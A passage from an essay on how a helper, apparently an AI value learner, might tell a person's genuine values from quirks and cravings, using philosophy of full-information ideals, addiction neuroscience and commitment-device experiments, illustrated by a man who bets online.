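One person can also get different results by considering the same desires in a different order. Suppose their brother Tom resolves each clash as he notices it by getting rid of the weaker desire. He wants thrills (strength 3), safety (4) and a voyage round the world (5), and safety clashes with both of the others. If he compares thrills with safety first, he gives up thrills, then gives up safety for the voyage. If he compares safety with the voyage first, he gives up safety and has no reason to give up thrills. In principle, Tom could restore his desire for thrills once safety had gone, but if he has really lost that desire, he may not want it back.

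Wei Dai conceded that reflective equilibrium might not be unique or even well defined. He said he used it mainly as an example of what "actual values" might mean, to show that the argument from evolution was incomplete. But if the result of reflection depends on where a person starts, his opponents can't assume that everyone's values will stay complex. Someone who starts with a strong intuition that values should be simple may well end up with simple values.

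### Can anyone compare all the lives?

Perhaps starting points would matter less if people knew everything relevant. Brandt's and Railton's theories rely on full information, but philosophers have questioned whether one person could have it in the sense the theories require.

In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), David Velleman objected that people can represent the same fact in ways that move them differently. The bettor loses £48 a month, or £576 a year. He could picture the figure, a pile of banknotes, or the week by the sea that his family didn't have. All three are accurate. Brandt wanted the facts to be as vivid as possible, but picturing the lost holiday isn't just a more vivid way of picturing the number.

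In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel considered advisers like Railton's Lonnie-Plus. To say which of a person's possible lives would be best, the adviser has to know what each is like from the inside. But for someone who has known only an Amish life, not knowing about the alternatives is part of what that life is like. An adviser who remembers many other lives can't experience it that way.

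The adviser might live each life in turn, forget it, and get all the memories back at the end. Sobel doubted that anyone who had been through this would be fit to judge. He also suggested that an adviser with such wide experience might see our ordinary lives much as we see life after severe brain damage, and even think we would be better off dead.

*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Connie Rosati, 1995) raises the objection that bears most directly on quirks, which is that what someone takes in from an experience depends on her own traits. A timid man can't find out what climbing is like for a fearless one unless he becomes fearless, and then he can no longer appreciate a quiet life as a timid man does. Suppose his adviser is a fully informed version of himself. An adviser who keeps the man's traits will misjudge some of the lives, but if the adviser sheds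 them, it's unclear why the man should care about the advice. So we can't use such an adviser to decide whether timidity is a quirk without first deciding whether the adviser is timid.

One reply is that people rarely need to compare every possible life. The bettor has to choose between a few ways of spending his evenings, and he has tried most of them. He can also talk to people who have given up betting. This gives him far less than full information, but perhaps enough to reject some options.

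Another reply is to have a separate adviser for each life and let the advisers negotiate. No one adviser then has to keep every life in mind, but someone has to choose the negotiating rules, and different rules could produce different advice.

### Many ideal selves

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith grants that people could become fully informed, but asks which of the many possible informed versions of a person should count. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. This Joe can explain the result only as a bit like happiness, and warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He may have seen something precious or gone badly wrong. Carlsmith can't dismiss him for having lost the original Joe's values, because this kind of theory defines those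 values as whatever the ideal Joe values.

The difficulty also arises with less exotic changes. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements or bad logic but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether the ideal version of himself has read it. He already knows what the book would do to him, so learning more facts about it wouldn't settle the question.

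The bettor could go by his present opinions about how to reflect, but these may conflict or be mistaken, and it isn't clear why they should overrule his other attitudes. Going by the opinions he would have after ideal reflection is circular, and it excludes very little, because a man who has been brainwashed may sincerely approve of brainwashing. Carlsmith concludes that people must partly decide for themselves how much authority to give their imagined selves. On this view, the bettor can't simply discover whether betting is one of his values, because part of the answer depends on a choice he hasn't made.

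Carlsmith also says we may be able to live with a lot of indeterminacy. None of the plausible ideal versions of him wants to spend its life eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can be confident that those things aren't worth pursuing, even if the versions disagree about much else. Similarly, some men are clearly bald, although nobody can say exactly how few hairs a man must have to count as bald.

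We can apply this to the sisters by treating every penalty from 1 to 6 as reasonable. Treating everyone alike and avoiding danger survive at every penalty. A tic with strength 0, meaning the person doesn't care about it, is dropped at every penalty if it clashes with anything she keeps. The other two desires are unsettled. If someone convinced us that no reasonable penalty exceeds 4, putting one's children first would also clearly survive, and only thrill-seeking would remain in doubt. But we would need an argument for that limit that didn't rely on our liking the result.

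### Boredom, thrills, risk and family

Wei Dai said he might plausibly discard boredom when cousin_it asked him about it, since he sometimes wished he didn't get bored so easily. He did feel some aversion to a future in which people happily repeated the same thing forever. But he suspected this aversion came from wanting to look like someone who enjoys a challenge, and he didn't want to base his preferences on that. He was similarly unsure why he would keep his sympathy for other people.

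*Rationality Reading Group*, a series of discussion posts on Yudkowsky's essays, summarizes his view that an arbitrary machine built to maximize expected utility would probably have neither boredom nor sympathy as humans know them. But a motive isn't a quirk just because a good decision-maker doesn't need it. Few people would call a love of music a quirk, and a good decision-maker doesn't need that either.

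Boredom is easier to classify if we separate the feeling from the interest in variety that it serves. A man who gives up on every book after ten pages may want to be less restless without wanting to read one page forever. How quickly he gets bored looks like a quirk, but his interest in variety could well survive reflection.

We might test thrill-seeking by offering a climber a simulated mountain that feels exactly like the real one but can't kill him. If he is happy to switch, he values the sensation and only put up with the danger to get it. If he refuses, he may care about actually reaching the summit, or about the danger itself. But Rosati's problem arises here, because a cautious adviser and a bold one may disagree about how good the climb is.

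Caution about large losses is likely to survive reflection, but caution about small bets may not. Suppose someone turns down a coin toss that would win her £110 or lose her £100, although it is worth £5 on average. She might explain that each extra pound matters less to her than the one before. But the economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that if this is her only reason, and she would refuse the toss however rich she was, she must also refuse a coin toss that would lose her £1,000 or win her any sum, even £1 billion. Few people would accept that. On reflection, she could start taking small bets, or she could decide that she dislikes risk itself, apart from what she stands to gain or lose. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a theory of rational choice that allows for such a dislike.

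Partiality to one's own family is hard to give up, because a mother who considers doing so will think of her children. Anna still gives it up because it clashes with treating everyone alike, perhaps too quickly. A woman can put her children first at bedtime and treat every applicant alike at work, which leaves less inconsistency to remove. So reflection can settle some conflicts by limiting where a desire applies, without removing it.

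### Dropping too much and keeping too much

Many who defend the complexity of value also think that value is fragile, meaning that losing even a small part of it could be disastrous. LessWrong compares this to dialing a phone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right doesn't connect you to someone 90% like your friend. If we kept every value except novelty, for example, people might spend eternity replaying one perfect experience.

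How much we would lose by leaving out a value depends on how values combine. Suppose someone has ten values, each fully satisfied with a score of 1, and leaving one out drops its score to 0. If the scores are added, the total falls from 10 to 9, but if they are multiplied, it falls from 1 to 0. Novelty may be closer to the multiplied case, but a taste for pistachio ice cream surely fits the added one. According to Nesov, Wei Dai had earlier suggested that the complex parts of value might not matter much, and that a simple summary could still capture a worthwhile share. Someone can therefore believe that values are complex without believing that they are fragile.

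Mistaking a quirk for a value also does harm. A helper that treats the bettor's urge to gamble as a value will arrange more bets, and one that treats his nervousness about small losses as a value will buy him warranties on small appliances such as kettles. He can usually correct these mistakes later, whereas someone who has lost a desire may have no wish to recover it. This is a reason to be cautious about discarding desires, though a weaker one for addiction, which may be harder to escape the longer he waits.

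Deferring to reflection makes more sense for a person who doesn't yet know what he wants than for someone who already cares deeply about his brother. The argument for always deferring is that if different procedures agree, we learn something important, and if they don't, there was no right answer to miss. But the person who cares about his brother still has something to lose if an arbitrary procedure leads him to stop caring.

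A later commenter on *What's wrong with simplicity of value* suggested that reflection should rank desires instead of deleting them. He approved of writing his novel more than of reading funny websites, but he didn't object to the websites after a good day's writing. If he deleted the lesser desire, he would lose the chance to satisfy both someday. Ranking seems sensible for boredom and thrill-seeking, which a helper could give a small weight and indulge when nothing important was at stake. It would be a mistake for Wei Dai's man who slaps himself whenever he sees red, because the helper would show him red things at such times to make him slap himself.

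## Does the brain mechanism behind an impulse show that it is not a value?

A neurologist might try to show that the man who slaps himself doesn't value being slapped by tracing the reflex through his nervous system and finding no goal there. This may seem more direct than asking what he would want after reflection. People often reason the same way about addiction when they hear that a craving is just dopamine and conclude that the addict doesn't really want the drug. Many people who have tics don't describe them as movements without a purpose, even though tics seem to be the safest case for this inference.

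### Tics and the urge before them

Before a tic, people often feel an uncomfortable sensation that builds up and fades once they have performed the tic. They describe it as tension, pressure, an itch, or energy that has to get out. *Premonitory urge in tic disorders* (Wohlgemuth, Watson and colleagues, 2025) brings together 155 studies of this urge. Estimates of the share of people with tics who experience it range from 37% to 93%, and older children and adults generally report it more often than young children do. In one sample of 28 people, 71% believed that their tics were voluntary responses to the urge, as did 67% in another sample of 50.

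The cursing in Wei Dai's example could be voluntary in this sense. *Myoclonus and other jerky movement disorders* classifies purposeless obscene outbursts as complex tics, and adds that people may perform tics deliberately to relieve a growing urge.

People can also hold back tics. In *From urge to action*, Zamboni, Federico and colleagues (2026) describe this as effortful, with inner tension rising in the meantime, and infer that people have partial voluntary control. In the sample of 50, 88% said the urge got stronger if something prevented them from performing a movement tic. Capriotti and colleagues asked children to suppress their tics but let them take a ten-second break to tic freely whenever they liked. After the researchers excluded one outlier, children with stronger urges took more breaks.

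It is less certain that people tic to get relief. Of 291 adults in one study, 97% reported relief after at least one of their tics. But when Wellen and colleagues had 11 people rate their urges continuously on a slider, the urge rose in the second after a tic for seven of them, then fell four to nine seconds after the tic for six of those seven. People also recall first noticing the urges about three years after their tics began, on average. So relief may explain why adults tic but not how their tics started, although small children may have urges they can't yet recognize or describe.

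If a man with a tic curses to relieve an urge, the cursing has a purpose. He wants the relief, much as Alexander wanted relief when he scratched his shingles. But the man could lose both the urge and the cursing without missing either, so a helper needn't count cursing among his values. We can conclude this without knowing which part of his brain produces the tic.

Trevor Robbins has compared the addict's feeling that he must take the drug to the urges of Tourette syndrome, and suggested that perhaps neither is really a motive. The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge doubt that anyone experiences looking for drugs as an involuntary twitch. An addict may have to raise money, find a dealer and negotiate a price, often in difficult circumstances, which takes planning. Robinson and Berridge think he is powerfully motivated, but by something other than pleasure.

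### Wanting without liking

In the 1980s most neuroscientists believed that dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to one another, produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes how Berridge and his colleagues tested this on rats, which, like babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. The researchers used a toxin to destroy 98–99% of the dopamine in brain regions involved in reward. The rats then never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they still licked their lips as usual when someone put a sugar solution into their mouths. They could also still learn, through aversion training, to find the taste disgusting. When the researchers stimulated the dopamine system in other rats, the animals pursued food more eagerly but showed no more sign of enjoying it.

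Robinson and Berridge therefore distinguish wanting, a pull towards a thing, from liking, the pleasure of having it. They call the pull incentive salience. A cue such as the sight of a syringe can trigger it, and the person needn't be conscious of it. According to their theory, first published in 1993, repeated doses of a drug make a susceptible person's dopamine system react more and more strongly to anything he associates with that drug, so the pull grows stronger even though the drug gives him no more pleasure than before. This change in the dopamine system can last for years after he stops taking the drug.

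In one experiment, rats came to want something that only hurt them. Whenever a rat encountered a metal rod that gave mild but painful shocks, the researchers stimulated its amygdala, a region that can activate the wanting system. Rats normally avoid such a rod after one or two shocks. These rats hovered over it, touched it repeatedly, and climbed a barrier to get back to it. When the researchers paired the same stimulation with sugar, the rats pursued sugar and ignored cocaine, and when they paired it with cocaine, the rats did the reverse.

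Nobody has done this to people, but Fischman let cocaine users choose between two buttons. One delivered salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too small to feel. The users said both were worthless and often insisted they had pressed them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

Most addictions aren't this extreme. In a study that followed drinkers for ten years, those who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high. Robinson and Berridge point out that their theory never required addicts to enjoy a drug less over time. They accept some of the blame for the misunderstanding, because a diagram in their original paper showed liking going down.

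George Koob and others hold a rival theory that addicts mainly take drugs to escape the distress of withdrawal, which would make drinking more like relieving the urge before a tic. Robinson and Berridge agree that many people drink for this reason, but note that people often relapse months after withdrawal has ended. A helper would need to know which theory fits a particular drinker. If he drinks to escape distress, relieving it some other way may give him what he wants, but if the sight of a bar makes him want to drink, he may need a route home that avoids it.

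The bettor's nine o'clock message is a cue of this kind. Smokers who work as flight attendants typically feel no craving for most of a long flight, then start to crave a cigarette as landing approaches. The bettor's urge may likewise come and go with the message. Robinson and Berridge proposed their theory for drugs, but they now think it also applies to some gamblers, partly because brain scans show that compulsive gamblers react unusually strongly to gambling cues. Uncertainty also seems to make a cue more attractive. Rats are more attracted to a cue that is followed by food half the time than to one that is always followed by food.

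This research bears on the earlier assumption that the message can push him towards betting without making a bet worth more to him. That assumption looks much more plausible if the message makes him keener to bet but he doesn't enjoy betting any more than he does on other evenings.

### Three ways to value an option

In *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, Muehlhauser (2012) hoped that neuroscience might separate values from quirks more generally. Following a chapter by Peter Dayan (2011), he held that at least three brain systems evaluate a person's options and that all of them influence the choice.

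The Pavlovian system makes an animal approach attractive things and withdraw from unpleasant ones. In an experiment by Hershberger (1986), food moved away when animals approached it and would have come closer if they had backed away, but they couldn't help approaching. The habitual system, which specialists call model-free, stores how well an action has turned out and repeats what worked. The model-based system predicts where each action would lead and picks the one with the best outcome. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for cheese, and someone poisons the cheese. The model-based system can take the poison into account, but the habitual system still favours the lever, because it stores a value for pressing without a record of what pressing is for.

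An example with invented numbers shows the difference. The bettor used to enjoy the site, so his habitual system has stored a value of 8 for opening it. Each evening there is now worth −2 to him, and after each one the system moves its stored value a tenth of the way towards what he got. After n evenings the stored value is −2 + 10 × 0.9^n, which first becomes negative after the sixteenth evening. A model-based system with an accurate estimate of what an evening was worth would favour staying away on the first night.

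Muehlhauser thought that on reflection he might reject the outputs of the Pavlovian and habitual systems, since they evolved as less demanding substitutes for planning. The model-based system might then contain something like a utility function, hidden by interference from the other two, which would make extrapolated volition much easier to work out. He offered this tentatively and acknowledged that nobody knew whether the model-based system used a coherent utility function.

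Yudkowsky was suspicious of such a convenient answer. He expected someone to say that love and friendship had been in the other two systems. A reader of the post asked where the model-based system gets its ultimate goals. The bettor can predict by planning that a bet will lead to excitement and perhaps to unpaid rent, but something else has to make excitement attractive and unpaid rent alarming. A later commenter suggested that the basic signals of good and bad come from the system Muehlhauser called Pavlovian. If so, removing that system would leave the model-based system without goals.

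Another reader objected that natural selection had worked only on what the three systems did together. The planner might give something a value of 5 when it is really worth 20, because another system had always supplied the remaining 15. If comforting a crying baby is like this, anyone who kept only the planner would badly underrate it. Someone else reported that the part of his mind that does arithmetic seemed willing to kill a million people to save a million and ten, and that his revulsion seemed to come from elsewhere.

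A further objection is that a method for pursuing goals isn't a set of goals. Three systems could pursue the same goals by different methods, as in the example with the stored value. The bettor's habit and his planning system pursue the same thing, but the habit relies on an old estimate of it, so correcting the estimate wouldn't change his values. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the habit is part of the planner, which turns wants into acts, and not part of the reward.

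One commenter thought people would reject most of what all three systems produce. Muehlhauser agreed, since he had only proposed to start from the model-based system's preferences and extrapolate. But then whether a preference is kept depends on reflection rather than on the structure of the brain.

The threefold division now also looks too neat. Researchers usually identify a habit by checking whether an animal keeps working for a reward that has lost its value. Robinson and Berridge object that intense wanting would also keep the animal working, and they call the split between goal-directed actions and habits artificial and too simplistic. The dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that habit theorists associate with automatic behaviour, also contributes to wanting.

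The simple systems are also not always as simple as Muehlhauser supposed. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) cites an experiment on rats that normally dislike very salty water. When the rats became short of salt, they started to want the water before they had tasted it in that condition. A system that relied only on earlier results would have led them to avoid it.

### Switching a craving on and off

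Doctors have sometimes caused cravings by accident when treating Parkinson's disease, which destroys cells that make dopamine. Many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors. Some of these patients then begin to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively. Weintraub, Koester and Potenza (2010), in *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, assessed 3,090 patients, with raters who didn't know each patient's medication. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* adds that the researchers chose patients at random during routine clinic visits in the United States and Canada, and that a manufacturer supported the study.

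When Weintraub first presented the results at a conference, the medical news site MDedge reported that 17% of patients on agonists had at least one of the four disorders, compared with 7% of the others. For pathological gambling alone, the rates were 3.5% and 1.6%. The researchers observed patients at a single point in time and didn't assign the drugs, so the two groups may have differed to begin with. But *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found a similar gap in Luxembourg, with problems in 15.4% of 253 patients on agonists and 6.9% of 217 others. The problems also became more common among agonist users over two years.

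There is less evidence about what happens when patients stop taking the drugs. Lu, Xun and Wang, in *Pathological gambling in a patient on piribedil*, cite a follow-up study in which reducing or stopping the drugs brought varying degrees of relief. Kon, Ueno and colleagues (2018), in *The factors associated with impulse control behaviors in Parkinson's disease*, knew of only four earlier reports on how often the behaviour goes away. Stopping also has a drawback, since the tremor of Lu and colleagues' patient came back.

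Suppose a man who has been careful with money for sixty years starts gambling a few months after being prescribed a dopamine agonist for Parkinson's disease. Almost everyone would blame the drug, and would hesitate to say that he had always secretly valued gambling. But *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, also counted excessive devotion to hobbies among these impulsive behaviours, and found it in 14.7% of patients. If a patient takes up woodcarving because of an agonist and loves it, the drug has caused that too, but few people would tell him that he doesn't really value it. Low dopamine can also make patients apathetic. If a man loses interest in seeing his grandchildren and treatment restores it, few people would dismiss that interest as a side effect.

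Brain damage can end a craving. In *Damage to the Insula Disrupts Addiction to Cigarette Smoking*, Naqvi and colleagues (2007) studied 69 people who were smokers when they suffered a brain injury. In 19 of them, the injury damaged the insula, a region that helps people sense the state of their bodies. Wohlgemuth and colleagues also link this region to the urge before a tic. Thirteen of the 19 quit smoking, and 12 of those remembered quitting easily within a day of the injury, with no relapse and no further urge to smoke. Of the 50 people with damage elsewhere, 19 quit, but only 4 remembered quitting in this way.

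Joutsa and colleagues (2022) mapped brain injuries in 129 smokers. The injuries that ended an addiction were in many places, but they shared a pattern of connections to the rest of the brain. In another group of 186 people with brain injuries, those whose damage fitted this pattern had a lower risk of alcoholism.

Drugs may be a less drastic way to reduce a craving. Hendershot and colleagues (2025) ran a nine-week trial of semaglutide, a diabetes and obesity drug that reduces appetite, in 48 adults with alcohol use disorder who weren't looking for treatment. Participants were randomly assigned to weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo. Those on semaglutide drank less when offered alcohol in a laboratory, craved it less from week to week, and had fewer drinks on the days they drank, but they didn't drink on fewer days. The trial was small, and an earlier placebo-controlled trial of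 a related drug, exenatide, in 127 patients found no significant reduction in heavy drinking overall (Klausen and colleagues, 2022).

These studies are good evidence that a craving depends on particular parts of the brain and can disappear without much effort. But semaglutide also makes people less interested in food, and that doesn't show that people don't value eating. A different injury could end someone's love of music as abruptly as damage to the insula ended those smokers' urges.

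### Hunger, love and heroin

Every desire has a physical cause, so if a physical cause kept a desire from being a value, people would have no values. For example, Pedersen and Prange (1979) got some virgin female rats to behave like mothers by injecting the hormone oxytocin into their brains. Human parental love is more complicated, but it also depends on brain chemistry. A mother who read about that chemistry would have no reason to stop caring about her son.

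One could exclude from a person's values only the desires that come from a malfunction. Noggle (2016), in *Addiction, Compulsion, and Persistent Temptation*, describes such an argument by the philosopher Timothy Schroeder. On Schroeder's view, someone desires a thing if his reward system treats it as a reward. Normally, each repetition of a rewarding activity strengthens the motivation to do it less than the previous one did, which stops any one activity from crowding out the others. Addictive drugs bypass this limit by releasing dopamine directly. Schroeder concludes that an addict's motivation to take the drug is stronger than his desire for it, so something other than desire moves him.

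This would let us exclude part of the pull of heroin without excluding parental love. It is less helpful with the bettor, because a betting site puts no chemicals into his brain. Dill and Holton (2014), in *The Addict in Us all*, therefore see no reason to think that gambling makes the reward system malfunction, although Robinson and Berridge suspect that some people's systems become oversensitive without drugs. Even if we knew who was right, a malfunction is only a departure from what the system evolved to do, which doesn't tell us whether a motive is a value. The woodcarver's new passion may come from a malfunction, while a healthy brain can make someone crave one more chocolate that she knows she won't enjoy.

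Robinson and Berridge compare addiction with starvation. Starving people dream about food and can hardly look away from it. Their wanting system has become extremely sensitive, like an addict's, but food is plainly worth having for them. So an unusually strong reaction in that system doesn't show that what a person wants is worthless to them.

Dill and Holton argue that addictive desires are an extreme version of desires everyone has. When a rat or a person enjoys something, the wanting system creates a lasting desire for it, which later cues can trigger. This desire doesn't depend on believing that the thing will be pleasant or good. Drugs make such desires far stronger than the pleasure warrants, but other things also produce strong ones. For example, about 90% of rats choose sugar over cocaine when offered both.

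Dill and Holton distinguish addictive desires from habits such as nail-biting. Someone who notices that he is biting his nails can often just stop, but noticing that he is reaching for a cigarette doesn't make him want it any less. Holton would prefer to keep the word "addiction" for desires produced by drugs, while Dill would also apply it to gambling that has become sufficiently hard to control.

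If they are right, anyone who excludes the bettor's urge because of the kind of desire it is must also exclude ordinary hunger and sexual desire, which few people would leave off a list of human values.

### What the desire responds to

Perhaps we should ask what a desire responds to rather than which brain chemical is involved. Dill and Holton contrast cravings with what they call cognitive desires, which depend on reasons. In an example of Holton's that Noggle quotes, someone wants a clever device for peeling garlic but stops wanting it, without any struggle, once they discover that it doesn't work.

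Noggle calls this quashing, and thinks it also protects people from disaster. Someone resisting a doughnut usually still feels tempted by it, but the temptation goes if he hears that it has rat droppings in it. Some addicts' motives persist even after news of this kind. In studies of pilots and doctors who would lose their jobs if they failed a drug test, 80–90% stayed off drugs. Other writers cite this as proof that addicts can choose, but Noggle is more struck by the 10–20% who took drugs despite the threat to their jobs.

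We can apply the same test to a case that a reader put to Muehlhauser. Kelly can't stop thinking about pickle milkshakes, but she would find one disgusting. If she tries one and the craving goes away, she was mistaken about what it would be like. If she hates it but still craves one the next day, the craving no longer depends on her experience of drinking it. Fischman's cocaine users resemble Kelly in the second case, because they kept choosing a button although they felt nothing from it and believed it was worthless. A helper would have little reason to count such an impulse among a person's values.

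Persistence alone doesn't disqualify a desire as a value, though. In another of Noggle's examples, a man who learns that the corner shop has no Guinness loses his motive to go there, but he wants a Guinness as much as before. A desire for something for its own sake doesn't depend on a further purpose, so it will survive news that would end a desire for something merely useful, just as parental love survives a great deal of bad news about the child.

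What a father wants to do changes with what he learns about his daughter. If he finds out that his constant help is making her anxious, he will want to help less. His affection for her grows out of years of knowing her. He may hate sitting in a hospital at three in the morning and still think it worthwhile. A craving can persist when the person neither enjoys its object nor thinks it worth having. Unlike a craving, Huck Finn's sympathy for Jim responds to experience, though not to his principles.

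Sotala proposes a simpler rule, conjecturing that people's most important values involve liking and that wanting something without liking it may be closer to a compulsion. He says this needs more investigation. The example of the father in the hospital suggests why, because a helper that counted only what people enjoy would leave out much of what parents do for their children.

A researcher could record how eager the bettor is to bet and how much he enjoys it, on evenings with and without the nine o'clock message. If the message adds eagerness but no enjoyment, and he sees nothing else worthwhile in those bets, the helper can block the message without taking away anything he values. He may still get some pleasure from the bets he makes without it, and more from talking to his brother while he makes them. Brain scans might help to show that the pleasure is real, but the helper couldn't use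 them to determine how much of it is worth risking the rent for, or whether it should count at all if the man calmly decides that he wants no pleasure from gambling.

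## Do people's attempts to bind themselves reveal what they value?

Every Monday, the bettor decides that the pleasure of betting isn't worth risking the rent, and he blocks the site. Economists call the block a commitment device, a way for a person to restrict or penalize his own later choices. It looks like better evidence of his values than what he tells his wife, because it takes some effort, and better than his record of bets, because he does it when he is calm. But by Thursday he makes the effort to undo it, so we need a reason to treat the blocking as better evidence of his values than the unblocking.

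### The day before and the night itself

The standard model of such a week is a formula for present bias that the economist David Laibson made popular in 1997. It values a plan at

u₀ + β(u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + …)

where u₀ is what the person gets now, the other terms are what he gets in later periods, and β is a fraction that shrinks everything except the present. (The full version also discounts each further period of delay a little, which hardly matters over a few days.)

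Suppose a night of betting gives the man pleasure worth 10 and does him harm worth 15 later, in lost money and quarrels at home, and β is one half. The day before, the pleasure and the harm are both in the future, so he halves both, and betting is worth (10 − 15)/2 = −2.5. Staying in is worth 0, so he plans to stay in. When the evening comes, he counts the pleasure in full and halves only the harm. Betting is now worth 10 − 7.5 = +2.5, and he bets. He hasn't learned anything in the meantime, and he enjoys betting as much as he expected to.

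He changes his mind in this way only if the later cost is between 10 and 20. If it were below 10 he would plan to bet and then do so, and if it were above 20 he would stay in as planned. With a milder bias, such as β = 0.9, the range narrows to between 10 and about 11.

If he foresees what he will do, he should be willing, the day before, to pay up to 2.5 for a block. Someone who wrongly expects to keep to his plan sees no need for a block, even if his bias is just as strong. So a man who never blocks the site isn't necessarily content to bet.

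People who half understand their bias can do worse than people who don't suspect it. Suppose the bettor thinks his β is 0.6. He expects betting to be worth 10 − 9 = 1 on the night, so he signs up for a fine of 2, payable later, which he thinks will feel like 1.2, enough to stop him. On the night, betting is worth 2.5 and the fine feels like 1, so he bets and pays the fine. *When Commitment Fails* describes a savings experiment where something like this may have happened. Low-income people chose their own savings plan and their own penalty for abandoning it, and 55% defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had set the penalties too low.

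The formula also suggests a way to test why the bettor asks for the site back on Thursdays. Suppose unblocking it took a day. On Thursday he would then be deciding about Friday, and because the pleasure and the cost of betting would both be in the future, the formula predicts that he would leave the block in place. If he asked for the site back anyway, present bias couldn't be the whole reason, and his wife would have to take more seriously the possibility that he wants to bet.

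### Bargaining with later selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie has studied such reversals since the 1970s, beginning with pigeons. In an experiment published in 1974, a pigeon could peck a key for a little food at once or wait briefly for more. Most of the birds nearly always pecked. Ainslie then added a differently coloured key that they could peck earlier to prevent the tempting option from appearing. Three of the ten pigeons pecked it consistently, and so forced themselves to wait for the larger meal.

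The pigeons presumably had no opinion about what makes a good life. They bound themselves because their preference changed as the food got closer, and a person might do so for the same reason. So self-binding doesn't by itself show endorsement in Frankfurt's or Watson's sense.

Ainslie attributes the reversals to how animals and people discount delayed rewards. A reward of size A that is D days away is worth about A/(1 + kD), where k measures impatience. This curve is steep at short delays and flat at long ones, so a small reward can briefly look better than a larger one when the small one is about to arrive. Laibson's formula is a simplified version of this one.

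Ainslie describes a person as a series of selves. Each is in charge for a while and cares what the later ones will do, but can't give them orders. Their situation resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by letting the others down, although all do better if nobody does. Each evening, the bettor would most like to bet tonight and have all his later selves stay in, which is worth +2.5 to him.

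He can't have this if he treats tonight as a sign of what he will do on other nights. Betting tonight is worth +2.5, but from where he stands now, each later night of betting is worth −2.5. If he thinks that giving in tonight means giving in tomorrow as well, the total is 0, and if it also means the night after, the total is −2.5 and he stays in. A resolution can therefore hold even when nothing outside him prevents him from betting, because if he broke it he would lose confidence in what he will do later. He may still argue that tonight doesn't count because it is the cup final. Ainslie thinks this is why people prefer rules that leave little room for exceptions, such as never betting at all.

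These rules can also do harm. One lapse can destroy a person's confidence and lead to many more, and someone who fears a lapse may keep to a rule long after it has stopped doing him any good. Ainslie doesn't regard any of the selves as the real one, so his theory explains why the man blocks the site on Monday but doesn't imply that what he wants on Monday is what he values.

### Paying for a restriction

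If people know they have present bias, some of them should pay to restrict their own future choices. Becker and Murphy's rational addict never would, because he expects to agree later with whatever he plans now. Experiments on self-binding can therefore help distinguish present bias from rational addiction, which Gruber and Köszegi could not do with their data on smoking.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) ran an experiment with 2,000 smokers in the southern Philippines. Bank staff approached smokers in the street and offered 781 of them, chosen at random, a savings account that paid no interest. A smoker who accepted deposited at least 50 pesos (about a dollar) and could add more each week. After six months, he took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned his money if he passed and gave it to charity if he failed.

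Only 11% signed, and 66% of those who did failed to quit. But in a surprise test after a year, with no deposits at stake, smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than smokers in a control group. That is a large effect, because only about 10% to 18% of the control group passed, depending on how the researchers counted people who missed the test.

The people who signed seemed keener to stop, as 74% of them had predicted that they would quit within six months, compared with 48% of those who turned the offer down. Yet 72% of those who turned it down had also said that they wanted to stop smoking at some point. They may have doubted that the account would help, or been unable to spare the money. Treating their refusal as proof that they valued smoking would contradict what most of them said.

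*Alcohol and Self-Control* (Schilbach, 2019) provides the clearest evidence that people will pay for a restriction. Schilbach paid 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, to visit an office every evening for three weeks and take a breath test. Some could choose between a scheme that paid 120 rupees if they arrived sober and 60 if they didn't, and one that paid a flat sum. About half chose the sobriety scheme when the flat sum was 120 rupees, although the sobriety scheme could never pay them more. About a third still chose it when the flat sum was 150, which meant losing at least 30 rupees a day, or a tenth of a typical day's earnings.

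Drivers on the sobriety scheme were about 13 percentage points more likely to arrive at the office sober. But they drank almost as much over the whole day as before, because they mostly postponed their drinking until after the visit. The scheme paid them only for being sober at the office, and many told the researchers that they wanted to drink less, so the postponement doesn't show that they valued sober afternoons rather than less alcohol. We can tell from their choices that they wanted help controlling their drinking, but not how much they would ideally have drunk.

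Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, came closer to measuring an ideal amount. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements and had them install an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set daily time limits. Changes to the limits took effect only the next day, a delay that should counter present bias, as the bettor's case suggests. Nobody paid the group to set limits, but 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. The group used the six apps for 22 minutes a day less than the control group did, a 16% reduction. Its members would also give up $4.20, on average, to keep the feature for three weeks.

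Allcott and colleagues use an economic model to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the time people spend on these apps. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief about the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) add that these problems account for less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The researchers also guided participants in setting limits that matched their stated ideals, and they expect that the feature alone would have had a smaller effect.

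A self-imposed limit is better evidence of what someone values than a complete block. A woman who allows herself half an hour of Instagram a day has shown that she sees some value in it, and Allcott and colleagues stress that people can overuse something and still get a lot out of it. If the bettor could cap his stakes at £10 a week and chose that over blocking the site, his wife would learn that he wants some betting in his life. She couldn't tell from a complete block whether he wants any, since he might choose it only because he can't trust himself to stop at £10.

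### Contracts in both directions

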